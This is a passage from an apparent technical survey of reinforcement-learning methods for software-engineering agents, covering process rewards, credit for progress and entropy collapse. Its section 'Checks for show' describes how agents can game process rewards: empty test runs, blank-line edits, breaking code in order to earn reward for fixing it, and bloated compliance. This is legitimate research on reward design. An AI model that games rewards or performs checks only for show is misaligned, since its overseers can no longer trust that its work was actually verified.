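Wu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 4,578 R2E-Gym tasks and tested each checkpoint three times. On SWE-bench Verified, the 14-billion-parameter model reached 34.7% after 400 steps, compared with 32.1% when it trained on test results alone. The gain after 270 steps was 2.2 points, and the 32-billion-parameter model gained 1.1. The reported standard deviations, between 0.5 and 1.7 points, reflect variation across repeated tests of a checkpoint, not variation between training runs.

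They also ran a control in which failures received random bonuses of the same size. After 270 steps, that model solved 30.9% of tasks, compared with 31.0% with no bonus and 33.2% with the judge's real rankings. The share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts fell from 45.0% to 42.8%. The gain therefore depends on which rollouts the judge prefers, and breaking ties at random doesn't reproduce it.

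Next, they counted what the 14-billion-parameter agents did in 1,500 evaluation rollouts for each method:

| Behaviour | Test results only | With BSR |
|---|---|---|
| Post-edit test rate | 0.301 | 0.311 |
| Looked at a relevant file before editing anything | 0.733 | 0.748 |
| Rate at which searches led to edits | 0.465 | 0.494 |
| Test runs per rollout | 0.747 | 0.797 |
| Test runs after an edit, per rollout | 0.746 | 0.797 |
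| Searches per rollout | 4.74 | 4.06 |
| Edits per rollout | 12.46 | 12.16 |
| Steps per rollout | 28.90 | 28.42 |

Wu and colleagues read these figures as consistent with stronger investigation and verification. The evidence for verification is thin. If the post-edit test rate is the share of rollouts that ran a test after an edit, the difference is 15 rollouts in 1,500, or 1.0 percentage point. Its standard error is about 1.7 points, so it could easily be chance.

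The shift is also too small to account for the gain in accuracy. A rise of 2.2 to 2.6 points means 33 to 39 more solved attempts in 1,500. Even if all 15 additional tested rollouts had succeeded because of their tests, more than half of the gain would still need another explanation. Better tests, as opposed to more of them, might contribute, but the counts don't record quality. And almost no rollout ran a test before editing under either method, since total test runs and test runs after an edit are nearly equal. (The counts may miss scripts that agents wrote to reproduce the bug.)

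Another possible explanation is that part of the reward acts as a hint about the solution. According to its instructions, the judge can see the human developers' patch while it compares rollouts. Wu and colleagues include the patch to help the judge identify relevant work, and they don't directly reward similarity to it. But because the patch shows where the bug is, the judge can favour rollouts that went to the right place. Fewer searches and a higher rate of searches that led to edits would fit this explanation. The ablations vary the ranking, the reward formula and which outcomes are ranked, but not the judge's access to the patch.

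Ranking only the successful rollouts is one way to separate careful passes from lucky ones. In one ablation, doing this with instructions that favour evidence, targeted edits and caution about regressions raised accuracy by 1.0 point, but lowered the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts by 1.0 point. Ranking only the failures in the same experiment raised accuracy more, by 2.2 points.

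BSR increased training time by about 20%. The 14-billion-parameter model's logged entropy loss rose during training, which is the opposite of entropy collapse if the log records entropy itself.

### A separate judge for verification

A reward aimed more directly at checking appears in the work of Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Orchard*. After each rollout, a judge model reads the issue, the agent's reasoning and commands, shortened outputs and the final patch. It then gives seven scores from 0 to 1. One concerns the fix. The other six concern the agent's own verification, including whether its tests address the reported behaviour, how much of that behaviour they cover, and whether they could tell a broken version from a repaired one. The process reward is a weighted average:

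$$r_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{d=1}^{7} w_d\, s_d$$

The fix has a weight of 0.15, and the six verification scores share the remaining 0.85. The relevance of the agent's tests has the largest single weight.

In the DeepChem task, a script that checks for nine rows after the user's operation should score well for relevance, while a run of the existing tests, which miss the bug, should score poorly. To make that distinction, the judge receives the names of the official tests and the human patch. Its instructions say it must not mark the agent down for a fix that differs from the human patch or for not running tests the agent could not see. Penalties depend on how the agent responds to evidence, so the judge should penalize it for submitting after ignoring a failed check, but not for getting an error message during exploration.

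By this measure, a correct fix without any testing would score about 0.15, and a wrong fix that the agent had tested well could score higher. Wrong fixes with high scores should be uncommon, because a relevant test would usually have failed. But because they are possible, the process score can't replace the test result.

Peng and colleagues compare several versions of reinforcement learning on the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The figures are averages over three evaluations on SWE-bench Verified:

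| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 61.4% |
| Test results, with balanced groups | 69.1% |
| Test results plus imitation of a stronger model | 69.3% |
| Rubric-based process reward | 69.7% |

"Balanced groups" is a sampling method that generates up to 16 rollouts of a task and selects eight, including three to five passes where possible. It uses no information about how the agent worked, yet it accounts for a gain of 7.7 points. The run with the rubric ended 0.6 points higher (nine more solved attempts in 1,500), with a standard error of about 1.7 points. The three trained models are too close to rank.

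Peng and colleagues nevertheless regard the rubric as the more informative result, because they think it improved both success and verification. During training, the solve rate rose from about 60% to a peak of 70.3%, and the average score the judge gave rose to 0.76. Training partly optimised for that score, so we would expect it to rise. It would be more informative to have the same judge score the model trained on test results alone, since that model may also have learned to verify its work.

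### Credit for progress

*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rewards measurable progress. It defines a potential, a number that describes how far the agent has come at each step, and gives each action credit for the change it causes in that number.

One part of the potential measures navigation. Each file relevant to the fix scores 0.2 once its path has appeared in a search result and 1 once the agent has seen its contents, and the navigation potential is the average of these scores. The researchers identify the relevant files from dataset annotations or from the human patch.

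The other part measures the state of the code. Let $p$ be the share of initially failing target tests that now pass, and $b$ the share of initially passing tests that now fail. The verification potential is:

$$\Phi^{\text{veri}} = p - 0.1\,[b > 0] - 0.5\,b$$

The bracket equals 1 if anything has broken and 0 otherwise, so even one broken test among thousands brings a noticeable penalty. The overall potential is $0.05\,\Phi^{\text{navi}} + 0.2\,\Phi^{\text{veri}}$.

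To measure it, Cui and colleagues keep a second copy of the repository in a separate sandbox. Whenever the agent changes a file, the second sandbox repeats the change and runs the hidden tests while the agent keeps working. In one training run, this happened about four times per rollout and added only about two seconds to each.

Earlier steps also deserve some credit for later progress, since a correct edit usually depends on having found the right file. The credit for step $t$ is therefore:

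$$C_t = r_t + 0.2 \sum_{u>t} 0.9^{\,u-t}\, r_u$$

Here $r_t$ is the change in potential at step $t$. A further term penalises badly formatted commands. The trainer adds this credit to the outcome advantage, which is again computed without dividing by the standard deviation.

Applied to the DeepChem task, which has one relevant file and one target test, the formula gives the following credits. The sequence of steps is illustrative:

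| Step | Change in potential | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Search lists the right file | +0.01 | 0.046 |
| Read the file | +0.04 | 0.072 |
| Run the user's script and see ten rows | 0 | 0.036 |
| Make the correct edit | +0.20 | 0.200 |
| Rerun the script and see nine rows | 0 | 0 |
| Submit | 0 | 0 |

The verification potential depends on hidden tests that the trainer runs, so despite its name, it doesn't reward the agent for verifying anything. Reproducing the bug earns 0.036 because a good edit follows, but a pointless command in the same place would earn the same amount. The final check earns nothing, though it would have received part of the credit for a repair if it had revealed a mistake that the agent then fixed. Reading the relevant file is the only checking step that earns credit directly.

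Cui and colleagues trained on 1,952 Python tasks and compared several rewards in the same harness. On SWE-bench Verified, averaged over four attempts per task, the results were:

| Training | Tasks solved | Turns per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.6% | 79.6 |
| Test results only (GRPO) | 58.2% | 113.5 |
| Gated rewards | 57.9% | 107.4 |
| SWE-TRACE | 60.5% | 117.3 |
| SWE-MILE without credit for progress | 59.4% | 115.5 |
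| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 81.8 |

Sun and colleagues' gated method rewards the format and choice of tool calls only when the final outcome is good enough. SWE-TRACE, from Han and colleagues, has a model score each rollout against a rubric written for the task and combines that score with the test result. Cui and colleagues ran both methods themselves, and developers rarely tune a rival's method as thoroughly as their own.

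The gain of 5.6 points over GRPO is well beyond evaluation noise, and most of it comes from credit for progress. Removing the hidden-test part of the potential lowered the score to 60.7%, and removing the navigation part lowered it to 62.0%. Increasing the weight on either part eventually reduced performance.

Training on test results alone made rollouts about 40% longer, and SWE-MILE brought them back almost to their original length while solving more tasks. The number of turns doesn't indicate how many were checks, but the comparison weakens the assumption that an agent needs longer rollouts to do better work.

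Li and Shi had tried a similar signal, the share of failing hidden tests that an agent's patch made pass, on SWE-bench and found it useless. Two thirds of the 48 tasks had only one failing test, so the share could only be 0 or 1. On the other third, a 30-billion-parameter model made none of the tests pass in 156 rollouts. The model that Cui and colleagues started from already solved more than half of SWE-bench Verified, so it made partial progress that could be rewarded. Their formula is also still informative when a task has a single test, because it identifies the edit that made the test pass.

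### Checks for show

The standard objection to process rewards is that an agent can learn to perform the rewarded steps without serving their purpose. Suppose a rule gives a reward of 0.1 each time the agent tests a new edit. An agent could add a blank line, run a test that always passes, and repeat. After ten rounds, its total reward would equal that of a correct fix. In one of the SWE-smith runs, the agent ran tests 12.9 times per rollout. It might have been checking its work carefully or doing something close to this empty repetition, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

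Li and Shi report a milder version from their experiments. In a series of file-handling tasks, the process reward stayed at full strength after the agent had learned to follow the rules, and the agent's rollouts became bloated with unnecessary compliance. They recommend fading out the process reward once the agent follows the rules reliably.

SWE-MILE's formula guards against rewarding repetition. The changes in potential along a rollout add up to the difference in potential between the first and last states, so a loop that ends where it began adds nothing to the total. Rereading a file has no effect because the navigation score keeps its highest value. Adding blank lines or running tests also leaves the potential unchanged.

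An agent might also break something to earn reward for repairing it. If it breaks one of 100 passing tests, the potential falls by 0.021, and the repair raises it by the same amount. The credit passed back from the repair reduces the penalty for the destructive step only slightly, to about −0.017. Cui and colleagues took the idea from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who proved that rewards based on changes in a potential don't change the best policy. The credit passed back to earlier steps is an addition that their proof doesn't cover.

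Penalties carry the opposite risk, since the surest way to avoid a penalised action is to do nothing. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. In a theorem-proving experiment, they penalised proof steps that caused errors and removed all other rewards. Success collapsed to roughly zero in all three training runs. When they added rewards for compliant steps, two runs still collapsed and the third succeeded completely.

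Keeping an outcome reward helps but doesn't guarantee safety, as their TerminalBench figures can illustrate. The agent trained without penalties succeeded in 12.2% of rollouts and averaged 3.71 violations per rollout. If the reward subtracted a fixed penalty per violation, any penalty above 0.033 would make that behaviour score lower than doing nothing. The agent would then have to learn to avoid violations before it learned to give up.

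Li and Shi advise penalising only specific bad actions and never the absence of a good one, because an agent that does nothing can't take a bad action. Skipping a test is such an absence, which makes it awkward to penalise. They therefore define the fault as an action, such as submitting an untested change. An agent can still avoid that fault by changing nothing, so they pair each penalty with a credit for the correct behaviour and keep the outcome reward as the main incentive.

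Rules can also be irrelevant to the task. On a benchmark of airline customer service, Li and Shi applied general rules such as confirming before making a risky call. The agent stopped making risky calls, and training collapsed within a few iterations. Training didn't collapse with rules drawn from the airline's policies, but the agent did no better on average than with the outcome reward alone.

Another safeguard is to keep the process reward subordinate to the test result. BSR does this by bounding the process reward, and gated rewards do it by giving no process reward unless the outcome is good. In the theorem-proving comparison, a credit that depended on eventual success was the most consistent of the rewards tested. But a gated reward gives no guidance when every rollout fails, which is when a process reward can help most. BSR still gives guidance in that case, but with no passing rollout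 to rank above the failures, its bound can't prevent checks done for show, and the agent learns only what the judge scores highly.

The quality of the judge therefore matters a lot, and the evidence on using the policy as its own judge is mixed. Li and Shi tried replacing their rules with the agent's own judgment in an experiment with a small customer-service agent that almost always failed. The model caught every violation and raised few false alarms, but training on its verdicts left 0.94 violations per rollout, compared with 0.38 for the rules. They attribute this to the false alarms, which made up about 6% of the violations it flagged. The judge in BSR was less reliable by a different measure. Its agreement with a stronger outside model was generally 0.6 to 0.7, where guessing would give about 0.5, and it declined late in training, but accuracy still improved. BSR's judge only had to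 choose between two rollouts, it could consult the correct patch, and the test result still determined most of the reward on tasks where some rollouts passed.

Cui and colleagues object to model judges more generally. They group SWE-TRACE with a rubric-based reward model from Huang and colleagues, and argue that such scores are estimates without a direct link to working code. *Orchard* partly addresses this objection because its judge evaluates what a test examines, so an empty test should score low. A trainer could partly check this mechanically by running the agent's test on the original code, where it should fail, and on the human fix, where it should pass. In Orchard's training run, the solve rate rose along with the judge's score, so the agent was at least not raising that score at the expense of correct fixes.

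## Loss of exploration and how to prevent it

Training can only reinforce what the agent sometimes does, so neither a reward for running tests nor a pass/fail reward can teach an agent to run tests if it never runs any. One explanation for skipped checks is that training narrows the agent's behaviour. As successful behaviour becomes more probable, the agent tries fewer alternatives, until its rollouts hardly ever contain the checks it would need to learn from. The remedies leave the test reward unchanged and modify the training update so that the agent still makes rare choices sometimes.

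### How a habit drops out of the samples

Suppose an agent reproduces the bug in 5% of its rollouts. Then 66% of groups of eight rollouts contain no reproduction. If the rate is 1%, the share is 92%. The reward reinforces the habit only when a rollout that reproduces the bug also passes. If 36% of careful rollouts pass, as in the earlier examples, about 14% of groups contain such a rollout at the 5% rate and 3% at the 1% rate.

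A complete set of checks requires several choices, so it becomes rare faster than any single step does. Suppose the agent decides separately whether to read the relevant code, reproduce the bug and test its edit, and does each with a probability of 50%. One rollout in 8 includes all three steps, and 66% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one such rollout. If each probability drops to 20%, the entropy of each choice falls only from 0.69 to 0.50 nats, but just one rollout in 125 includes all three steps, and only 6% of groups contain one.

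Once an agent rarely reproduces bugs, training doesn't necessarily make the habit rarer. In a group where no rollout reproduces the bug, the advantages add up to zero, so if each rollout makes that choice once, the update makes skipping the step neither more nor less likely. Loss of exploration therefore explains why the agent doesn't regain the habit better than it explains why the agent lost it. The initial loss could come from a tight budget, a series of lucky passes or chance.

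Some evidence suggests that checking depends on uncertainty. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that when models reason in text, self-verification, error correction and connectives such as "because" and "however" tend to appear where entropy is high. If training removes the uncertainty at those points, it might remove the checks as well. But this is a correlation found in written reasoning, where a model can check its work by writing a sentence, without calling a tool.

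Overconfidence may also link entropy collapse to skipped verification. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models with more severe entropy collapse are more poorly calibrated, meaning their confidence is a worse guide to their accuracy. An agent that is too sure of its patch might submit it untested, although the study doesn't test this in coding agents.

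### Why rewarding success lowers entropy

The usual account of entropy collapse comes from Ganqu Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. For a small update, the change in entropy at a given point in a rollout is approximately:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\ln \pi(a),\; \pi(a)\,A(a)\big)$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability of action $a$, $A(a)$ is its advantage, and $\eta$ is the step size of the update. The covariance is positive when actions that are already likely tend to have higher advantages.

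*CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the formula from changes in the model's logits, the raw scores that the model assigns to every possible next token and converts into probabilities. When the logits change slightly, entropy changes by minus the covariance between each token's log-probability and the change in its logit. The update changes each logit in proportion to the token's probability times its advantage, and substituting this change into the covariance gives the formula.

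Reinforcing a likely action concentrates the probabilities further and lowers entropy, while reinforcing a rare action spreads them out and raises it. Penalties have the opposite effect, so penalizing a rare mistake also lowers entropy.

For example, suppose an agent submits without testing 80% of the time, and untested rollouts have an average advantage 0.2 higher than tested ones. With a step size of 1, one update lowers the entropy of this choice by about 0.014 nats, from a starting value of 0.50. If tested rollouts have the higher advantage instead, entropy rises by the same amount. But once the agent submits without testing 99% of the time, the same 0.2 difference in favor of testing raises entropy by only about 0.0002 nats, roughly 80 times less.

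Under the formula, training can also raise entropy. If testing is rare but useful, training should at first raise the entropy of that choice. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that entropy falls when the original model is already well calibrated to the reward, meaning that its likely actions are mostly its good ones. They also give a more general formula, because tokens in a real network share parameters, so updating one can affect others.

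Ganqu Cui and colleagues measured the fall in eleven open models from four families, which they trained with three algorithms and no KL penalty. In every case entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while the validation score rose. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. The relationship between the two fits a simple curve:

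$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

In this equation, $R$ is the validation score, $H$ is the entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve implies a ceiling of $b - a$, the score when entropy reaches zero. On this view, a model improves by using up entropy and stops improving when none is left.

The same data also show that most of the improvement happened while entropy was falling fastest. The curve describes training without entropy protection, so we can't use it to predict how far the score would have risen with protection. The study used reasoning problems, and its scores don't measure how often a coding agent would read files or run tests.

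### Clipping that leaves room for rare choices

Clipping stops a token from contributing to the update once its probability has moved far enough. With a limit of 20% in each direction, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops contributing when it rises to 0.012. A token at 0.90 would stop at 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the upper limit only restrains tokens that are not already very likely.

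DAPO, a variant of GRPO, keeps the lower limit at 20% but raises the upper one from 20% to 28%. The difference adds up over many batches. If the token that starts a test run had a probability of 1% and every batch raised it as far as the limit allows, it would reach 50% after 22 batches with the 20% limit and after 16 with the 28% limit. In practice it would take much longer, since most groups would contain no test run to reinforce.

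*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that clipping raises entropy when it stops probabilities from falling further and lowers entropy when it stops them from rising further. A higher upper limit helps because it reduces the clipping that lowers entropy.

Petrenko and colleagues prove that if every probability stays within the clipping limits, these limits also bound the change in entropy. With DAPO's settings, entropy can fall by at most 20% or rise by at most 28% in one batch, but repeated falls can still cause a collapse over many batches.

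They also found that rounding errors can defeat this protection. Training software often rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits before it compares the new policy with the old one. The rounding errors are symmetric, but they raise the average ratio when the log-probabilities are converted back to a ratio of probabilities. An error of +0.1 multiplies the ratio by 1.105 and an error of −0.1 by 0.905, which averages to slightly more than 1. Rising probabilities therefore hit the upper limit too early and falling ones hit the lower limit too late, and both reduce entropy.

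The rounding changed the clipping of fewer than 0.1% of tokens. But when Petrenko and colleagues removed it and also switched to a more precise 16-bit number format, DAPO's entropy rose quickly in a setting where it had previously collapsed. They suggest that limited numerical precision may have caused some of the collapses in earlier work. A collapse in a single training run is therefore weak evidence about the reward unless researchers have ruled out numerical errors.

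### Restraining the tokens that drive the fall

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both from Ganqu Cui and colleagues, act on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance between log-probability and advantage. For each token, the trainer multiplies how far its log-probability is above average by how far its advantage is above average. A large product marks a token that was already likely and that the update would make even likelier. Clip-Cov leaves a small number of these tokens out of the update. KL-Cov keeps them in but adds a KL penalty that holds their probabilities near their earlier values.

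verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for the open-source training library verl, gives their results. The average gain over GRPO was 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model improved most on AIME, an American mathematics competition, with gains of 15.0% and 14.6% on the 2024 and 2025 problems. These are scores on reasoning benchmarks, so they support the claim that protecting entropy can improve answers but don't address checking.

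*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), cited earlier by its subtitle, *What Broke & Why*, describes training a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions with a search tool. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps, and learning stalled. Raising the upper clipping limit in a later version only delayed the collapse.

The fifth version combined the higher limit with Clip-Cov, which excluded about 2 in every 10,000 tokens from the update. That would be about nine tokens in a coding rollout of 43,500 tokens, the average length at the start of Du and colleagues' OpenHands run. Entropy oscillated with decreasing amplitude, then declined gently from about 0.73 to 0.64 nats by step 750.

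This was the best of the five versions, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of Clip-Cov. The first version started at an entropy of 0.188 nats, far below where the fifth settled, so the runs probably differed in other ways too. Verma also reports two evaluations of the fifth version, each with 500 questions per dataset, that gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. The book doesn't resolve this discrepancy.

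### A coding agent that collapsed in 30 steps

Verma then trained a coding agent, Qwen3-14B, on about 280 SWE-bench tasks with a pass/fail reward. The run used plain GRPO with clipping limits of 20% in both directions, no KL penalty and no other protection for entropy. Within 30 steps, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 nats and the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens. The rollouts in each group became identical, and so did their rewards. The training job continued without an error.

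Entropy fell by an average of about 8% per step, well within the 20% that the clipping limits allow.

This is the most dramatic collapse of a coding agent described here, but it isn't an example of an agent that keeps fixing bugs while skipping its checks, because an agent that writes four tokens can hardly edit a file or test the edit. The cause is uncertain. Verma suggests that the model settled on a short, safe output because almost every rollout failed. But a group in which every rollout fails produces no update, so the few groups with mixed results must have driven the collapse, unless it came from some other part of the set-up. One possible cause is the learning rate, which was lowered in the most stable later version.

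Five further versions, SW2 to SW6, tried to repair the run:

| Version | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SW1 | Plain GRPO | Collapse within 30 steps |
| SW2 | Clip-Cov and a small KL penalty | Entropy stopped collapsing, but the reward stayed sparse and noisy |
| SW3 | Stronger Clip-Cov and KL penalty, different learning rate | Stable entropy, falling reward |
| SW4 | Equal weight for long and short rollouts, plus rewards for activity | First stable reward, then overfitting |
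| SW5 | More tasks, constant learning rate | Another collapse at steps 18–22 |
| SW6 | Lower, gradually declining learning rate, stronger Clip-Cov and KL penalty, 10-turn limit | Stable to step 146, but no learning |

SW2 shows that the collapse was preventable, but it is unclear which change prevented it. According to one chapter of the book, each version made a single change, but according to another, SW2 was a bundle of fixes. SW6 changed at least five settings at once. Verma attributes the second collapse, in SW5, to the constant learning rate. If Clip-Cov was still active in that run, it wasn't enough on its own to prevent the collapse.

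SW6 solved the stability problem, but the agent got no better at fixing bugs. Its entropy fell slowly, from about 0.51 to 0.30 nats, and its average reward hardly changed, going from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at the end. Exploration helps only if some of the alternatives succeed, and with this model and these tasks, only about 5% of rollouts passed any test.

The set-up also made careful work difficult. GPT-4o's careful fix to the Requests library took 11 steps, one more than SW6 allowed. The extra rewards in SW4 and SW6 were for output length, the number of commands and producing a diff. The agent responded with more edits and more test runs, but it fixed no more bugs. Verma doesn't give counts of these steps, so we can't tell how often the agent checked its work in any version.

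### Controllers that keep entropy near its starting level

A fixed setting can be too weak at one stage of training and too strong at another. Petrenko and colleagues therefore measure entropy during the first round of training and adjust the update whenever it moves away from that level. Their main method, REPO, changes the advantage of each token according to how likely the token was. The practical version, REPO-R, uses:

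$$A' = A - \zeta\,|A|\,\ln \pi(a)$$

When $\zeta$ is positive, a rare token gets extra reinforcement in a successful rollout and a smaller penalty in a failed one. At the largest setting, $\zeta = 0.05$, both adjustments are 23% for a token with a probability of 1% and almost zero for a token with a probability of 99%. The controller doubles $\zeta$ when entropy is below its starting level and halves it when entropy is above. If halving $\zeta$ doesn't lower entropy enough, the controller makes it negative, which discourages rare tokens.

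A second method, ADAPO, instead adjusts DAPO's upper clipping limit. It raises the limit by 5% of its current value when entropy is too low and lowers it by 5% when entropy is too high, keeping it between 20% and 32%.

The researchers tested these methods on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to operate a set of apps. They trained Qwen3 models on 90 tasks and gave partial credit for the share of unit tests passed. Evaluation on 168 new tasks required every test to pass. The table shows averages over three training runs, with the entropy change measured at the best checkpoint:

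| Method | 8B: tasks solved | 8B: entropy change | 32B: tasks solved | 32B: entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46% | −64% | 67% | −57% |
| LOOP | 40% | −53% | 66% | −60% |
| GRPO with an adaptive entropy bonus | 48% | −6% | 71% | +27% |
| REPO-R | 49% | −9% | 73% | +7% |
| DAPO | 51% | +40% | 73% | +298% |
| ADAPO | 53% | −2% | 78% | +102% |
| GSPO | 56% | +2% | 69% | −14% |
| RLOO | 53% | +4% | 77% | −36% |

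LOOP is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. GSPO clips an average ratio for a whole rollout, as Du and colleagues do. RLOO scores each rollout against the average of the others and uses each batch once, while the other methods use it twice. Reusing a batch changes the policy more, and Petrenko and colleagues found that this tends to speed up the loss of entropy.

Every method that kept more entropy than GRPO also solved more tasks, except LOOP with the smaller model, which lost slightly less entropy than GRPO but scored 6 points lower. REPO-R, which differs from GRPO only in the adjusted advantage, gained 3 points with the smaller model and 6 with the larger. The standard deviation between runs of the same method was as high as 5 points, so the smaller differences between methods may be due to chance. Final entropy also doesn't determine the ranking, since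 RLOO lost 36% of its entropy with the larger model and was still among the best.

The timing of the loss of exploration seems to matter. A checkpoint's score correlated with the total entropy over training up to that point. Runs that had similar entropy for most of training and differed only in the last steps had about the same results. This fits the idea that exploration is most valuable early, while the agent is still discovering what works.

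Petrenko and colleagues report scores and entropy, not whether the agent inspected its data before acting or verified the result afterwards. The same is true of the benchmark results for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. *Reasoning with Exploration* examines verification, but in reasoning text. Verma comes closer to measuring how a tool-using agent behaves. The search agent's logs record every query, and in four later runs, the number of turns per question rose sharply about 15 steps before the reward fell. Because the agent was taking more turns, this isn't evidence that it had begun to skip work.

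### When there is too much entropy

The most obvious way to preserve exploration is an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards higher entropy in the policy's outputs. Verma tried this in the second and third versions of the search agent. Entropy still collapsed with a small bonus, while a large one let the policy raise its objective by becoming more random, and its output became incoherent. No constant bonus worked throughout training because the pressure on entropy kept changing.

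An adaptive entropy bonus is more promising than a constant one. In the AppWorld table, GRPO with an adaptive bonus came within 1 to 2 points of REPO-R. The main drawback was that an exact bonus requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, while REPO needs only the probability of the token the model chose. Petrenko and colleagues also prove that another version of REPO is mathematically equivalent to an entropy bonus. The failures in Verma's runs are therefore evidence against a constant bonus but don't rule out entropy bonuses in general.

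*Reasoning with Exploration* adds a capped term to the advantage of uncertain tokens and treats that term as a constant when computing the gradient. The update can then reinforce what the model wrote when it was uncertain without directly rewarding it for becoming more uncertain.

More entropy can also mean lower scores when the output isn't obvious nonsense. Petrenko and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics too, with these results on the 2024 AIME problems:

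| Method | Entropy change | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +28% | 53% |
| GRPO | +40% | 51% |
| REPO-R | +117% | 49% |
| ADAPO | +198% | 46% |
| DAPO | +519% | 43% |

Scores were lower the more entropy rose, whereas comparing each method with GRPO on AppWorld usually shows the opposite pattern. The test has only 30 problems, and the researchers chose the best checkpoint by its test score because they had no separate validation set. The limit of 4,096 tokens may also have especially penalised long, wandering solutions. Still, the methods ranked in the same order on the 2025 problems. Petrenko and colleagues think the Qwen3 models had little left to discover because they had already been heavily optimised for this kind of mathematics. AppWorld required more exploration.

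Low entropy alone is therefore a poor reason to stop or change a run. In Verma's mathematics experiments, an automatic rule stopped the best run at around step 50 because its entropy was low. After training resumed, the run's validation score rose from 0.586 at step 50 to 0.653 at step 70. The book now recommends stopping only when low entropy coincides with nearly identical rewards within groups and no improvement on held-out tasks.

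### Bringing back a lost habit

If narrowed behaviour is hard to reverse, a model that has lost its entropy should learn less from a new task. Petrenko and colleagues tested this by training the 8-billion-parameter model on either AppWorld or mathematics and then switching to the other. Models first trained with GRPO learned poorly in the second stage. Those first trained with DAPO or REPO started the second stage with more entropy and kept exploring. The pattern held in both directions, with three runs of each.

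This is the most direct evidence here that entropy collapse does lasting damage. But the second stage apparently used the same method as the first, so part of GRPO's disadvantage could come from continuing with a weaker method. A cleaner test would give all the models the same second stage.

Whether a training method preserves exploration also depends on the starting model, so a method that works for one model may not work for another. When Petrenko and colleagues repeated the AppWorld experiment with Qwen2.5-32B, LOOP no longer caused a rapid collapse, but RLOO did. Qwen2.5 solved nearly 40% of the standard test tasks before any reinforcement learning, while the Qwen3 models solved fewer than 10%.

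Even a good entropy controller may do little to preserve a particular habit, such as testing before submitting. REPO and ADAPO respond to average token entropy, which a single choice per turn between testing and submitting barely affects. REPO would favour a rare test run in a successful rollout, but it would equally favour any other rare token, such as an unusual file name. It can't favour a test run if no rollout in the group contains one.

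Putting the missing step back into the rollouts would be more direct. Li and Shi did this with a single synthetic demonstration after rewards alone had failed. A trainer could also start some rollouts from a partial solution in which the bug had already been reproduced. Comparing the rollouts in each group would then show whether attempts with a reproduction succeed more often. But the agent wouldn't have chosen that step, so the standard update would reinforce only what it did afterwards. To restore the habit, the trainer would also have to train the model on the opening steps, or reward it for taking them in rollouts that start from the beginning.

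## The case that outcome rewards suffice

A third explanation is that the problems come from the training pipeline and the tests, rather than from the pass/fail reward or the loss of exploration. Training may collapse because of faults in the pipeline, the software that runs rollouts, scores them and updates the model. Agents may skip checks because weak tests reward careless patches and sometimes reject careful ones. On this view, developers should repair the pipeline and the tests and leave the reward alone. Several groups have raised scores a lot this way without rewarding agents for checking, but their evidence is mostly about solved tasks and much less about how often the agents checked their work.

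### Leaving unfinished rollouts out of the update

An early example is Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), a coding agent built with the open-source project Agentica. The developers trained Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks using reinforcement learning alone, with no fine-tuning on rollouts from stronger models. A patch earned a reward of 1 if it passed a selection of the task's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. Over 200 updates, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%.

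The recipe combined several published changes to GRPO with a new one called compact filtering, which leaves a rollout out of the update, whatever its score, if it reaches the limit on context, steps or time before the agent submits. Together AI explains that an agent can stumble on a correct patch without knowing it and then edit unrelated files. If the tests still pass, the reward reinforces the aimless edits along with the fix. The developers also expect agents to test more rigorously when only a deliberate submission can earn the reward. In a comparison using a 14-billion-parameter model, the filter prevented or delayed a collapse in reward.

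Compact filtering can also preserve the advantage of checking when the budget is tight. In the earlier illustration, checking lost its advantage because a fifth of the rollouts that checked ran out of budget. If the trainer leaves those rollouts out and the others pass as often as before, checking regains its advantage. But nothing then discourages rollouts that never finish, and Song and colleagues' training collapsed with this filter.

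During training with the filter, DeepSWE's rollouts took more steps, with less text in each, which is the opposite of a drift towards quick submissions. Together AI also reports that the agent learned to consider edge cases and to look for existing tests that its patch might break. In one example, after its reproduction script passes, the agent writes a longer script for edge cases and tries to run the regression tests. The reward gave no credit for any of this. But the developers call these observations anecdotes and give no counts from before or after training. The examples show that a model can check its work carefully after outcome-only training, but they don't establish that the training made it more careful.

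### Larger groups and less drift

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, accept that outcome-only training often stalls on long tasks, but attribute this to two common practices. One is using small groups of attempts, which on hard tasks usually contain only failures and so provide no training signal. The other is training repeatedly on a small pool of tasks with too little constraint on how far the policy moves, which narrows its behaviour until it stops exploring.

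To fix the first problem, they choose the group size from a pilot run. If the hardest tasks succeed with probability $p$, and the trainer wants a fraction $\tau$ of their groups to contain both passes and failures, the group needs roughly this many rollouts:

$$n \gtrsim \frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

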